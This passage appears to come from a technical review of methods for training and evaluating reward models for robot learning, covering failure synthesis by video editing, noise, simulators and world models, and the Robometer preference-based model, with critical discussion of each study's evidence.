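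GPT-5 mini may miss its own mistakes, because it also described the videos and planned the scores for relabelled examples. For the test set, a person also reviewed each example and discarded those with the wrong score. But the reviewer could see the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasoning, which may have influenced close decisions.

### What RoboReward learned from the edits

The dataset has 54,135 examples, with 45,072 for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. The paper's list of sources shows that 9,337 of them are RoboArena rollouts scored by human evaluators, although its introduction describes all the examples as automatically generated. The other 44,798 come from Open X-Embodiment and include both the original successes and the edited versions. The scoring rules also differ between the two parts, since RoboReward's scores are defined by the final state and RoboArena's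 by the maximum progress.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, on the training examples. They compared 22 models, including these two, on the 2,831 test episodes. The table gives the mean absolute error on the five-point scale for some of these models, and for two versions of the 4B model trained on data with fewer edits. The overall error weights 23 subsets equally, so RoboArena counts for 1/23 of it despite supplying 1,000 episodes.

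| Model | All subsets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboReward 4B without clipping | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| RoboReward 4B without clipping or relabelling | 1.450 | 0.797 |

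RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, although the 20 competing models all date from 2025. GPT-5 mini came second, but it had helped to produce and check the test labels, which may have given it an advantage. RoboReward 8B was also uneven, with an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot that handles towels, roughly twice its overall error.

Fine-tuning the 4B model without the edits raised its error on this test from 1.032 to 1.450. Every Open X-Embodiment video in that training set had a score of 5, so the model probably learned to give high scores to any similar video. Adding relabelled videos reduced the error to 1.075, and adding clips reduced it to 0.845.

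On RoboArena, the edits made almost no difference (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from a single type of robot are too narrow and that the edits supply the missing variety. They may be right, but the test can't confirm it, because its low-scoring examples outside RoboArena are edited successes, and a model that has learned to recognise the edits will do well. The test would need recordings of real failures on other robots to show whether the edits help with them.

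In a more direct test, Lee and colleagues used DSRL to improve a policy for a WidowX arm on two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. They compared rewards from RoboReward 8B, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (a Google model built for robotics), and a person who rewarded only successful attempts. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving the monkey | Opening the drawer |
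|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was much better than the Gemini model, which in one case gave the top score to an attempt that left the drawer closed. The human reward still led to five more successes out of 20 on the monkey task and two more on the drawer task. RoboReward had already been trained on several thousand examples from the same type of robot. The team didn't train a policy with a reward model trained without the edits, so the experiment supports RoboReward as a whole more than it supports relabelling or clipping.

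Later studies found that relabelling did not fully teach reward models to recognise the wrong object. When Liang and colleagues trained a robot with RoboReward 4B, the model often gave the maximum reward for unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. *CriticHack* (2026) reports three training runs with RoboReward 8B on a drawer task, and in each run successes and wrong-object failures increased together.

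### Treating doubtful examples as a mixture

Another way to deal with doubtful labels is to accept that some are wrong and correct for this in the loss. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) does this for a reward model that judges short sequences of robot actions instead of whole videos. Each training example combines an instruction, an observation and the actions that followed in a successful demonstration.

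CounterAlign replaces either the instruction or the actions in an example and treats the result as wrong. It uses only replacements that are moderately similar to the original. To compare a new instruction with the original example, it searches the new instruction's demonstrations, multiplies scene similarity by action similarity, and keeps the highest product. A very high product suggests that the same actions suit both instructions, so the label "wrong" may be incorrect. If the product is very low, the mismatch is too obvious for the model to learn much from it.

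CounterAlign also makes examples by replacing both the instruction and the actions. The new actions come from a demonstration of the new instruction, with the robot in a similar pose, so they may well be correct. Kondoh and colleagues treat only these examples as a mixture of right and wrong, and use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on examples known to be right and others whose labels are unknown.

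Let D be the model's estimate of the probability that an example is right, and let ℓ = −ln(1 − D) be the loss for an example labelled "wrong". If a share π of the mixture is right, then

(1 − π) × average ℓ on wrong examples = average ℓ on the mixture − π × average ℓ on right examples.

The method can't compute the left side directly because the wrong examples aren't labelled, but it can estimate the right side by using the original demonstrations as the correct examples. Suppose π is 0.3 and the average ℓ is 0.60 on the mixture and 1.20 on the demonstrations. The estimate is then 0.60 − 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.24. Training reduces this figure instead of the full 0.60, so on average it doesn't penalise the model for recognising the correct examples in the mixture. If the estimate becomes negative, which can happen when the model overfits, the method replaces it with zero. The accuracy of the correction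 depends on the value chosen for π.

The team used the resulting reward to train π0.5 on existing demonstrations, then tested the model on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions or the task itself. On changed tasks, average success was 24.8% with imitation alone, 31.3% with reinforcement learning but no relabelling, and 41.0% with the full method.

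It is unclear whether the mixed examples contributed part of this gain, as Kondoh and colleagues claim. Adding these examples raised success on changed tasks from 35.8% to 40.5%, but lowered it from 41.0% to 37.5% when objects had moved. Across all four kinds of change, the average stayed at 64%. With 100 trials per setting, chance could explain differences of this size.

On a real robot, CounterAlign completed an average of 63% of the steps in four household tasks, compared with 48% for π0.5 trained by imitation, with ten trials per task. Training the extra networks takes at least five high-end GPUs, while imitation takes one.

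The same idea could apply to video reward models. A target of zero is reasonable for a towel video paired with an instruction about a cup. But if two tasks share an object or a step, as with the banana and the bin, treating the pair as part of a mixture would be safer.

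## Generating new failures with noise, simulators and video models

Editing can only rearrange recorded frames, so an edited video of a success never shows a cup slipping from the gripper. To get such footage without waiting for a policy to fail, researchers can add random noise to a robot's actions, script a mistake in a simulator, or generate the scene with a video model.

### Ranking rollouts by noise

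D-REX, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, starts from a few demonstrations and needs no human judgments:

1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Choose a series of noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each step, the noisy policy takes a random action with probability ε and the imitator's action otherwise.
3. Run the policy several times at each level.
4. For any two rollouts with different noise levels, label the less noisy one as better.
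5. Train a reward on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then train a new policy on that reward.

The team used a single demonstration, 20 noise levels and five rollouts per level on two simulated walking and running robots. The 100 rollouts form 4,950 pairs, but 200 of these share a noise level and can't be ranked by it, so one demonstration yields up to 4,750 preference pairs. If falling over is more common in the noisier rollouts, the learned reward penalises it. A feature equally common at every level doesn't affect the ranking.

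These labels are right only if more noise makes the robot perform worse. Brown and colleagues assume that the demonstrator does better than random behaviour and that performance falls towards the random level as ε rises. In the two robot tasks and seven Atari games, average performance did fall almost steadily. But neighbouring noise levels in the robot tasks differ by only 0.05, so a lucky rollout at the higher level can easily beat an unlucky one at the lower level. D-REX would then label the pair the wrong way round.

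The final D-REX policy beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, losing only on Pong, where it scored −9.5 against the demonstration's 14. It scored 973 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, compared with 188 for the demonstration, and 2,072 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, compared with 1,168. These two scores come from the best of three training runs, and GAIL, an established imitation method, scored higher on Hopper, with 2,700. On Q*bert, D-REX scored 22,544 against 850, but by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

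### Accounting for the amount of noise

A ranking discards the size of the noise, which is the main objection of Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*. Take three rollouts with 0%, 1% and 100% noise and returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. The two parts of the loss that involve r₂ are

ln(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) + ln(1 + exp(−(r₂ − r₃))).

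For any fixed r₁ and r₃, this sum is smallest when the two gaps are equal, so r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. The reward therefore places the rollout with 1% noise halfway between the imitator and random behaviour, just as it would one with 50% noise. The effect is probably milder in practice, because a network can't easily give very different returns to two nearly identical trajectories.

Chen and colleagues measured how performance actually falls in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. The curve was usually S-shaped, with a sigmoid fitting it almost perfectly (average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption). They built this curve into their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR). It begins with AIRL, an algorithm that learns a policy and a rough reward together from the demonstrations. SSRR adds noise to the policy, scores the rollouts with the rough reward, and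 fits

σ(ε) = c / [1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))] + y₀

to the scores. It then trains a new reward so that the total over each rollout matches σ(ε).

Suppose the fit gives c = 1,000, k = −10, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0. The target return is then 953 without noise, 948 at 1% noise, 119 at 50% and about 1 at 100%. The 1% rollout now has nearly the same target as the clean one, as it should. SSRR learns by regression on these numerical targets and no longer uses preferences.

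AIRL trains the rough reward mainly to score the current policy, so it may score noisier behaviour inaccurately. The team therefore also added noise during AIRL training, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL. The table shows how closely the final learned reward correlated with the true one.

| Task | D-REX | D-REX on Noisy-AIRL rollouts | SSRR on Noisy-AIRL rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
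| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, better rollouts explain most of the improvement. On Ant, the same rollouts made D-REX worse, so the regression mattered much more. Policies trained with SSRR scored about twice as high as those trained with D-REX. For both methods, though, the team picked the best of five learned rewards by comparing them with the true reward, which isn't available on a real robot.

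They also taught a real arm to hit a topspin shot in table tennis from five demonstrations in which a person guided the arm. For this task, they added smooth disturbances to the joint speeds instead of choosing actions at random. The learned policy succeeded on 75% of its shots, compared with 20% for AIRL, and its successful shots were 32% faster than the demonstrations.

In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) criticise the use of noise. Its effect depends on timing, since a disturbance does little while the robot is idle but may ruin the attempt during a delicate movement. Random behaviour also isn't the worst possible. A HalfCheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards scores lower. Similarly, noise may make an arm drop a cup, but it will rarely make the arm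 place the cup carefully on the wrong plate.

The follow-up replaces noise with deliberately weakened policies, which learn from fewer demonstrations, use smaller networks or have most of their weights pushed towards zero. Pushing weights towards zero raised the HalfCheetah score from 2,853 to 8,022. On Ant, all three methods scored about 950, below the average demonstration, so the best way to degrade a policy seems to depend on the task.

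### Scripting failures in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can choose which mistake the robot makes. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong et al., 2026) divides picking up an object and placing it in a container into five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. For each episode, a program puts the object and the container in random positions in the simulator Isaac Sim. One tool proposes up to 50 grasps, and another plans a collision-free motion. The phases are then marked using the simulator's data. For example, the lift begins when the object leaves the table.

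The program creates a failure by disturbing one part of this procedure. The table shows each disturbance, the resulting progress label and the main check that an episode must pass.

| Type | Disturbance | Progress label | Check | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | None | Rises throughout | Object is lifted and ends near the container | 2,303 |
| Collision | Planner ignores obstacles | Rises until the impact, then decays | Robot hits something but doesn't lift the object | 2,511 |
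| Missed grasp | Grasp target is off to one side | Rises until the attempt, then decays | Object barely moves | 2,603 |
| Drop | Random rotations while carrying | Rises until the drop, then decays | Object was clearly off the table first | 2,295 |
| Jitter | Small random joint movements at every step | Lower than for a smooth success | A feasible plan exists | 2,514 |
| Recovery | Collision, followed by a new plan | Falls at the collision, then rises again | First attempt fails and the second succeeds | 255 |

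The checks are necessary because a disturbed robot often succeeds anyway. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or opening the gripper early, and replayed them in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Of the replays they kept for training, 580 still succeeded and only 242 failed, so labelling every altered replay as a failure would have made most of the labels wrong.

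The simulator records when a drop happens, so the timing of the label is reliable. The shape of the curve is a design choice, however, and another team might reasonably make progress fall to zero at once. The failures also have limited variety. Without the jitter and recovery episodes, which are not task failures, there are 7,409 failures of three types, and none involves the wrong object. By contrast, *RoboFailAtlas* uses 36 types to describe its policy failures.

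Fang and colleagues combined their 12,481 simulated episodes with 14,098 from existing sources, making 26,579 in total. The added episodes include 2,986 real ones from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, about half of them failures. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on this mixture. The model takes the instruction, the current frame and two earlier frames, and outputs a progress score and a one-word status such as "miss" or "fall".

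Training on failures reduced the average progress error from 0.131 to 0.081. The version trained without failures lacked both the scripted failures and the real ones from DROID, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the scripted ones contributed. The test episodes come from the same sources as the training data. On DROID alone, the full model's error was 0.259.

DenseReward did much worse on policy failures from another simulator. *RoboFailAtlas* tested the released version on its own test set and reported a progress error of 0.336 and a ROC-AUC of 0.640, where 0.5 is chance. Robometer had a similar error, 0.341, but separated successes from failures better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.748. Different definitions of progress could account for some of DenseReward's error, but they are less likely to explain its low ROC-AUC, because separating successes from failures doesn't depend on agreeing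 about partial progress.

### Using DenseReward to control a robot

Fang and colleagues first used the model to choose actions for a simulated arm. At each step, a program tried 28 short actions from the same starting state, including movements of 5 cm along each axis, and executed the one whose result the model scored highest. The gripper's closest distance to the object averaged 0.229 across three objects, compared with 0.267 for RoboReward 4B, the best competitor. These distances appear to be in metres, so the gripper typically stayed more than 20 cm from the object. The test therefore shows somewhat better guidance towards an object, but gives no evidence about grasping it.

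In LIBERO, the team used PPO to train π0 with the simulator's success reward plus a small reward for predicted progress. They scaled the progress rewards to total at most 1 per episode, so that these would not outweigh the success reward. The results were similar to or better than those with the success reward alone.

On a real arm, DSRL optimized a reward of predicted progress minus 1 at each step. A step at progress 0.2 gives a reward of −0.8, while a step at 0.9 gives −0.1, so the robot gets a higher total reward by making progress and finishing early. If the task succeeds, the final step has no penalty.

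| Task | DSRL alone | DSRL with DenseReward |
|---|---|---|
| Stack the cups | 60% | 80% |
| Put the ball in the basket | 40% | 70% |

Training took only about 20 real rollouts for the cups and ten for the ball, which is encouraging. But each success rate comes from ten trials, so the gains amount to two and three extra successes and could be due to chance. The team also didn't train a robot using a reward model trained without scripted failures, so these results don't show that failure synthesis caused the improvement.

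### Moving a recorded failure into another scene

A *world model* here is a video model that predicts what a camera will show if the robot makes a given series of movements. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) of NVIDIA use the company's Cosmos world model to reproduce failures that a robot has already made.

In their main task, an industrial one, a two-armed robot picks up a reel, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. They had 80 real recordings, 35 of them failures: missed pickups, slips during pickup and drops during the handover. They fine-tuned Cosmos on 66 recordings of successes and failures, training it half the time to predict the video from the robot's motion and half the time to predict the motion from the video.

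Each new failure combines the motion from a failed recording, the *donor*, with the starting scene from a successful one, the *host*. A program applies the donor's relative movements from the host robot's current pose and smooths the transition. It can also shift where the failure happens. The video model Cosmos then generates about three seconds of video from the host's first frame and the altered motion. In one example, the robot in the donor recording dropped a reel outside a bin, and the generated video shows the host's blue reel falling onto the table.

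Since the same motion can have a different result in a new scene, the team labels each clip by what it shows. An automated pipeline labels the clips and people check them. The team combined 27 donors with two hosts each and generated two versions of every combination, for a total of 108 candidates. They selected 75 clips showing a failure, which was the intended one in 69 clips and a different one in the other six. Across all their generation experiments on this task, they discarded 9.8% of the clips as unusable.

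The researchers then trained a detector to tell from 1.2 seconds of video whether a failure was happening, and tested it on recordings from a separate session.

| Training data | Average precision | Failure intervals detected | Clean episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.41 | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 0.51 | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

Average precision summarises how often alarms are correct across all alarm thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1. The generated clips seem to have helped, but the two detectors also differed in their training settings. Another detector trained only on real data, with fewer negative examples, a different loss weighting and fewer updates, had an average precision of 0.31. Changing those settings made as much difference as adding the generated clips. The team also corrected some test labels and excluded some recordings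 after looking at false alarms, which could make the final false-alarm counts too low.

Santhosh and colleagues repeated the test on three tasks from ViFailback, the dataset of two-armed robots in which people staged most of the failures. They trained two sizes of VLM to classify whole episodes, and accuracy rose in five of the six combinations of model and task. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 97.0% on putting a can in a drawer, but stayed at 58.5% on placing a vial and a test tube in a rack.

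Both experiments test failure detection, not reward learning. A detector only has to detect that the reel is falling, while a reward model must also measure how much the robot achieved. Three-second clips show little of a long task, so they are hard to use for assigning partial credit to a whole attempt. They could still provide preference pairs, because the host's real continuation and the generated failure start from the same frame.

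### Whether video models reproduce failures correctly

A generated video can look convincing and still show the wrong outcome. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models in *WorldFailBench* by letting policies act on generated frames and comparing the failures with those in a reference environment. In the RoboTwin simulator, they ran five policies on 20 tasks, 50 times each. They sorted failures into planning errors, such as choosing the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one.

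The world models misjudged the frequency of each type of failure by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Running the simulator a second time changed the frequencies by only 6.1 points, so chance doesn't explain the errors. The models also poorly predicted where a task goes wrong. When a policy called FastWAM had to arrange blocks by size, 66% of its simulator runs failed while grasping the small block and 16% while placing it. In videos from the DreamDojo model, the figures were 6% and 46%. Across policies, the correlation between real and predicted failure rates at each stage was between −0.12 and 0.10, compared with 0.90 when the simulator was run again.

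World models also tended to miss small changes that make a task much harder. The team chose 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate differed sharply. In 95.2% of the comparisons, the world model predicted too small a difference. Turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success from 100% to 0%, yet four of the seven models predicted an improvement.

The errors sometimes overstate failure instead of success. On one LIBERO task, DreamDojo showed almost every attempt failing to grasp a can of soup, while failure rates at that stage were 18% to 36% in the simulator. On a real humanoid robot, the average errors in failure type were smaller, between 9 and 24 points, but the test covered only two tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes.

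These results apply less directly to FailureGen, which supplies a fixed motion and labels the outcome afterwards, so the model doesn't have to reproduce how often a policy fails. It still has to respond correctly when the motion changes, and Xu and colleagues found that released world models often don't. One model they tested predicts a success value along with the video. On a group of LIBERO tasks, it gave failed action sequences an average value of 0.601 and successful ones 0.603.

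The team partly repaired this model by training it on their altered demonstrations, whose outcomes they had checked by executing the actions. The share of failures that it valued above 0.5 fell from 79% to between 30% and 43% across four training runs, but in the main run the share of successes that it classed as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On a real arm, the predicted video looked more like a success for 27 of 30 failures before similar training and for 10 of 30 after it. These results support FailureGen's decision to fine-tune Cosmos on failures as well as successes, though its 29 failed training recordings cover only three kinds of mistake.

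### Choosing between the three routes

| | Noise in the actions | Scripted simulator | Video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical realism | Exact if the robot is real | Depends on how well the simulator handles contact and friction | Weakest, because objects may move in impossible ways |
| Variety | Many clumsy errors, few purposeful ones | Any mistake that someone has scripted | Recorded mistakes in new scenes |
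| Label quality | Correct on average, but uncertain for a single pair | Reliable events and timing, with an invented progress curve | Depends on reviewing every clip |
| Main cost | One robot run per example | Building scenes and scripts | Real failures to copy, computing time and review |

Noise is the easiest of the three methods to add when a policy already runs in a simulator. Checking the outcome of each noisy rollout would remove many of the wrong labels, but it would give up D-REX's main advantage, which is that it needs no judgments. Scripted simulation makes more sense when the important mistakes are known in advance, and reconstructing the real workspace can make the images more realistic. Video models keep the appearance of the real scene without a simulator, but a team must first record some failures.

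Demonstrations altered to fail can sometimes be more useful for training than the same number of policy failures. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their world model on 140 altered demonstrations and another on 140 policy failures, with the same successful replays and number of training steps. The gap between the average values of successes and failures was 0.124 with altered demonstrations and 0.014 with policy failures. An altered demonstration matches the original up to the moment of the mistake, which may make the cause of the failure easier to learn. But the test also used altered demonstrations, which favours the model trained on them, and the two training sets differed in the type and timing of the failures.

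## Training a reward model on preference pairs

Liang and colleagues released Robometer in March 2026 and presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference. It learns from most of the kinds of failure described so far. Its training data include failed policy rollouts, noisy replays, simulated mistakes, relabelled successes and rewound videos. *SPUR* (2025) had already used a similar method on a smaller scale. It fine-tuned a VLM on progress labels, rewound videos to imitate failures, and added preferences over rewound and mismatched videos. Its tests covered simulated tasks in LIBERO and Meta-World, while Robometer uses about a million trajectories, mostly from real robots.

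### The dataset

The Robometer dataset, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot and from people.

| Source | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 846,139 | 79.9% |
| Sources with both successes and failures | 140,299 | 13.2% |
| Videos of people only | 37,030 | 3.5% |
| Matching human and robot videos | 35,902 | 3.4% |

Liang and colleagues don't say how many of these trajectories are failures. The 140,299 trajectories in the mixed sources include successes, and the "expert" category includes RoboReward's training examples, many of which have low scores. The team may also count an attempt more than once if several cameras filmed it.

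Simulators produced 102,202 of the mixed trajectories. The other 38,097, or 3.6% of the whole dataset, come from real robots, and nearly all are policy rollouts. They include 16,812 from SOAR, a project in which a VLM proposed tasks for a robot arm and judged the results. Many of SOAR's labels were wrong, and some tasks were impossible or already under way in the first frame. Liang and colleagues therefore had another VLM check the first, middle and last frames of each trajectory, and discarded 45% of the data.

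Preferences also make it possible to use recordings that end at unpredictable times. In Galaxea, a set of 108,118 demonstrations by a two-armed mobile robot, the delay between finishing the task and stopping the camera varies widely, so t/T would often be wrong. The team uses Galaxea only for comparisons, along with RoboArena, SOAR, AutoEval (a set of automatic policy tests) and the kitchen videos of Epic-Kitchens. Together these five sources contain 183,016 trajectories, about 17% of the total.

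### Building and labelling the pairs

Nobody watches two videos and picks the better one. During training, a program draws the videos and sets the label by a rule.

| Kind of pair | Better video | Worse video | Progress target for the worse video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quality | A success, or the attempt with more partial credit | A failure, or the attempt with less credit, under the same instruction | None |
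| Different tasks | The video that matches the instruction | A video of another task | 0 at every frame |
| Rewound | A segment played forwards | The same segment with some or all of it played backwards | Falls as the video runs backwards |

When the videos in a pair differ in quality, one of the cup reaching the plate ranks above one in which the robot drops it. Partial credit also lets the program compare two failures. However, the sampling code on Hugging Face pairs a failure without partial credit with a success for the same instruction whenever one exists. Like pairs built from binary labels, these pairs don't rank one failure above another.

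For pairs of different tasks, the program takes both videos from the same dataset half the time. Otherwise the model could often pick the right video by recognising the laboratory.

To make a preference pair by rewinding a video, the program picks three frames, say 10, 40 and 70. The better video runs from 10 to 70. The worse one runs either from 10 to 70 and back to 40, or backwards from 70 to 10. The program then puts the two videos in random order so that the reward model can't use their position to tell which is better.

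Training took 6,500 steps with 64 pairs each, or 416,000 pairs in total. It ran for about two days on four high-end GPUs.

### The three losses

Robometer starts from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The model reads the instruction, then the first video, then the second. Liang and colleagues insert a learned marker after each frame of the first video and another at the end of the whole input. Small networks, called heads, turn the model's internal representation at these markers into predictions. Each marker has access only to what comes before it, so a progress prediction for frame 5 can't depend on frame 6 or on the second video. The final marker has access to both videos.

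The total loss is the sum of three parts with equal weights:

L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success.

For the *preference loss*, the head at the final marker outputs the probability that the first video is better. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

The *progress loss* uses t/T as the target on successful videos, corrected for when the task actually ends. The head predicts a probability distribution over ten evenly spaced progress values rather than a single number. If these are 0, 1/9, 2/9, ..., 1, a frame with progress 0.25 lies a quarter of the way from 2/9 to 3/9, so its target puts probability 0.75 on 2/9 and 0.25 on 3/9, which gives a mean of 0.25. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and predicted distributions, averaged over the frames.

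Predicting a probability distribution over ten values lets the model represent uncertainty that a single number can't. If the gripper blocks the view of the cup, the model can put half the probability near 0.2, in case the grasp failed, and half near 0.6, in case it succeeded. The reward is still the average, 0.4, so the robot doesn't benefit directly from this extra information.

The *success loss* trains a third head to predict whether the task is complete at each frame. The target is 0 well before completion and 1 from completion onwards. The loss excludes frames just before completion because they are hard to judge, and reweights the two classes because most frames show unfinished tasks.

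Failed videos get no progress targets, except possibly for the last frame of RoboArena videos. Liang and colleagues say in one place that they use RoboArena's partial credit only to form pairs, because a robot can undo progress after getting credit for it, but elsewhere they say they also use it as the last frame's target. A training configuration on Hugging Face has the last-frame target switched off, but it is from a resumed run and may differ from the final model's settings.

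For each video in a pair, the program picks a random start and end and takes eight evenly spaced frames between them. If the model received every frame and failures tended to run longer than successes, it could choose the shorter video regardless of what happened to the cup. When the model scores a live attempt, it receives up to eight frames from the start to the present and predicts progress for the latest one. In a 100-frame video, the sampled frames are about 14 apart, so the model can miss a brief slip if the robot recovers before the next sampled frame.

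### How a comparison reaches the reward

In T-REX and D-REX, the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the summed rewards, so training can lower it only by changing those rewards. Robometer's preference loss can fall without correcting the rewards, because a separate head predicts preferences. That head could correctly put a 95% probability on the successful video while the progress head gives the video of the dropped cup a score of 0.9. The preference loss would be only 0.05, and no progress loss would apply to the failed video. The robot would still receive the wrong reward, because it learns from the progress head. In the robot-learning library LeRobot, for example, the reward function for the model that Liang and colleagues trained uses only the progress or success head.

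The two heads share the layers of the VLM. For the preference head to predict well, these layers have to represent the difference between a held cup and a dropped one, and the progress head can then use that representation. The loss doesn't require it to, so experiments are needed to tell whether the comparison improves the reward.

Liang and colleagues chose a joint comparison because it lets the model relate details of one video directly to the other. They also tried a Bradley-Terry version, which gives each video its own preference score. On unseen scenes, Kendall's tau was 0.33 with the Bradley-Terry version and 0.64 with the joint comparison. But as they describe it, the Bradley-Terry score is also separate from the summed progress rewards, so the result doesn't show how a T-REX-style loss on the rewards themselves would perform.

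### What preferences and failures add

In the main ablation, Liang and colleagues compared versions of Robometer trained with and without preferences and failed data, in two settings. In LIBERO, they trained on 1,709 successful demonstrations, added 1,929 failures for the last version, and tested on LIBERO-90, a set of tasks outside the training data. In the larger setting, they trained on RBM-1M and tested on new recordings from six robot and camera setups at three institutions. In the table, "Gap" is the average final reward for successes minus the average for failures.

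| Training | Tau, LIBERO-90 | Gap, LIBERO-90 | Tau, unseen scenes | Gap, unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Preferences, no failed data | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Preferences and failed data | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

On the unseen scenes, tau rose at both steps on all six setups. Some setups have only 24 to 36 trajectories each, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance. Tau here is computed by ranking trajectories by the progress head's final reward, so the preferences evidently improved the reward.

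VOC alone would not have shown most of the improvement. On unseen scenes, it was 0.93 for the model trained only on progress labels and 0.94 for the full model, because both predict rising progress on successful videos.

The progress head's reward seems to rank attempts about as well as the preference head, which was trained to compare them. This also suggests that the progress head makes good use of the shared layers. On pairs of videos from the unseen scenes that differed in quality, the preference head picked the better video 82.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, this corresponds to a tau of 0.825 − 0.175 = 0.65, almost the same as the progress head's 0.64. The comparison is only approximate because the two tests sampled their pairs differently.

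It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the preference loss, because the paper doesn't list the video edits used for each row. The code released on Hugging Face has a progress-only sampler that includes rewound, reversed and mismatched videos, but nothing confirms that the progress-only row used it. If that model was trained only on ordinary successes, some of the rise from 0.31 to 0.54 comes from the edited videos and their progress targets, and would have appeared without any preference comparisons.

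The LIBERO result is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the model was tested on new tasks but with the same kind of failure it was trained on. Liang and colleagues made the failures for both training and testing by adding random noise to the actions in successful demonstrations. On the unseen scenes, where the failures come from real recordings, failed data raised tau by 0.10, compared with 0.18 on LIBERO.

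The pretrained VLM matters more than any of these choices. When the team replaced it with an enlarged version of ReWiND's transformer but kept the preferences and failed trajectories, tau fell to 0.01 on unseen scenes and −0.14 on LIBERO-90.

RoboReward's 4B model had a tau of 0.50 on the unseen scenes. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so Robometer's larger dataset accounts for more of its lead than its training method does.

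### Training robots with Robometer

To see whether better rankings lead to better policies, the team first trained simulated robots from scratch on two LIBERO-90 tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. They compared the reward models from the LIBERO ablation, with five random seeds each. The robots learned fastest with the full version, needing a quarter to half as much practice as with a success-only reward. This is the most direct evidence that the gains in the ablation carry over to policies, though it covers only two fairly simple tasks.

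The team used DSRL to improve π0 on two tasks with a real arm. In one, the robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. In the other, it had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Each success rate comes from 20 trials after 10,000 steps of practice, which took about 40 minutes for the bowl task.

| Reward | Bowl | Corn and lid |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 20% | 20% |
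| RoboReward 4B | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 85% | 70% |

As in DenseReward's real-arm test, the reward in the bowl task was predicted progress minus 1, with nothing subtracted in the final step of a successful attempt. The corn task used the same rule for the lid stage but subtracted 2 at every step before the corn was in the pot. Rewards were therefore at most −1 in the first stage and at least −1 in the second, so moving on to the lid was always worthwhile, even if the progress predictions were poor.

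The reward models were also used to detect when an attempt had succeeded, and a person only reset the scene. Much of the difference between the two models seems to come from this success detection. During training, RoboReward correctly detected six successes and produced 45 false positives, often for the wrong object. Robometer correctly detected 18 and produced no false positives. In the corn task, RoboReward often classified corn that had landed beside the pot as a success, so the robot moved on to the lid too early.

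These results suggest that Robometer is the better tool for automatic practice. They are weaker evidence about the progress reward alone, since a false success also ends the attempt and rewards the wrong behaviour. RoboReward was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on complete attempts and the team applied it to unfinished ones. The difference on the bowl task, 17 successes against 11, could partly be chance. The team didn't train a real robot with the progress-only version of Robometer, so the real-robot results can't show how much the preferences contributed.

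The team tested several other uses:

- **Learning from a fixed dataset.** On a low-cost arm, policies trained on a mixture of good and failed recordings succeeded 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with the best alternative, on average over two tasks.
- **Finding useful recordings.** Robometer picked 100 segments per task from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot. A policy fine-tuned on them succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as one trained on the best competing selection.
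- **Choosing between predicted futures.** A world model proposed six possible continuations, and the robot followed the one that Robometer scored highest. Success at putting a toy ice cream on the right plate rose from 20% to 70% in ten trials, but each short sequence of actions took 28 seconds to compute.
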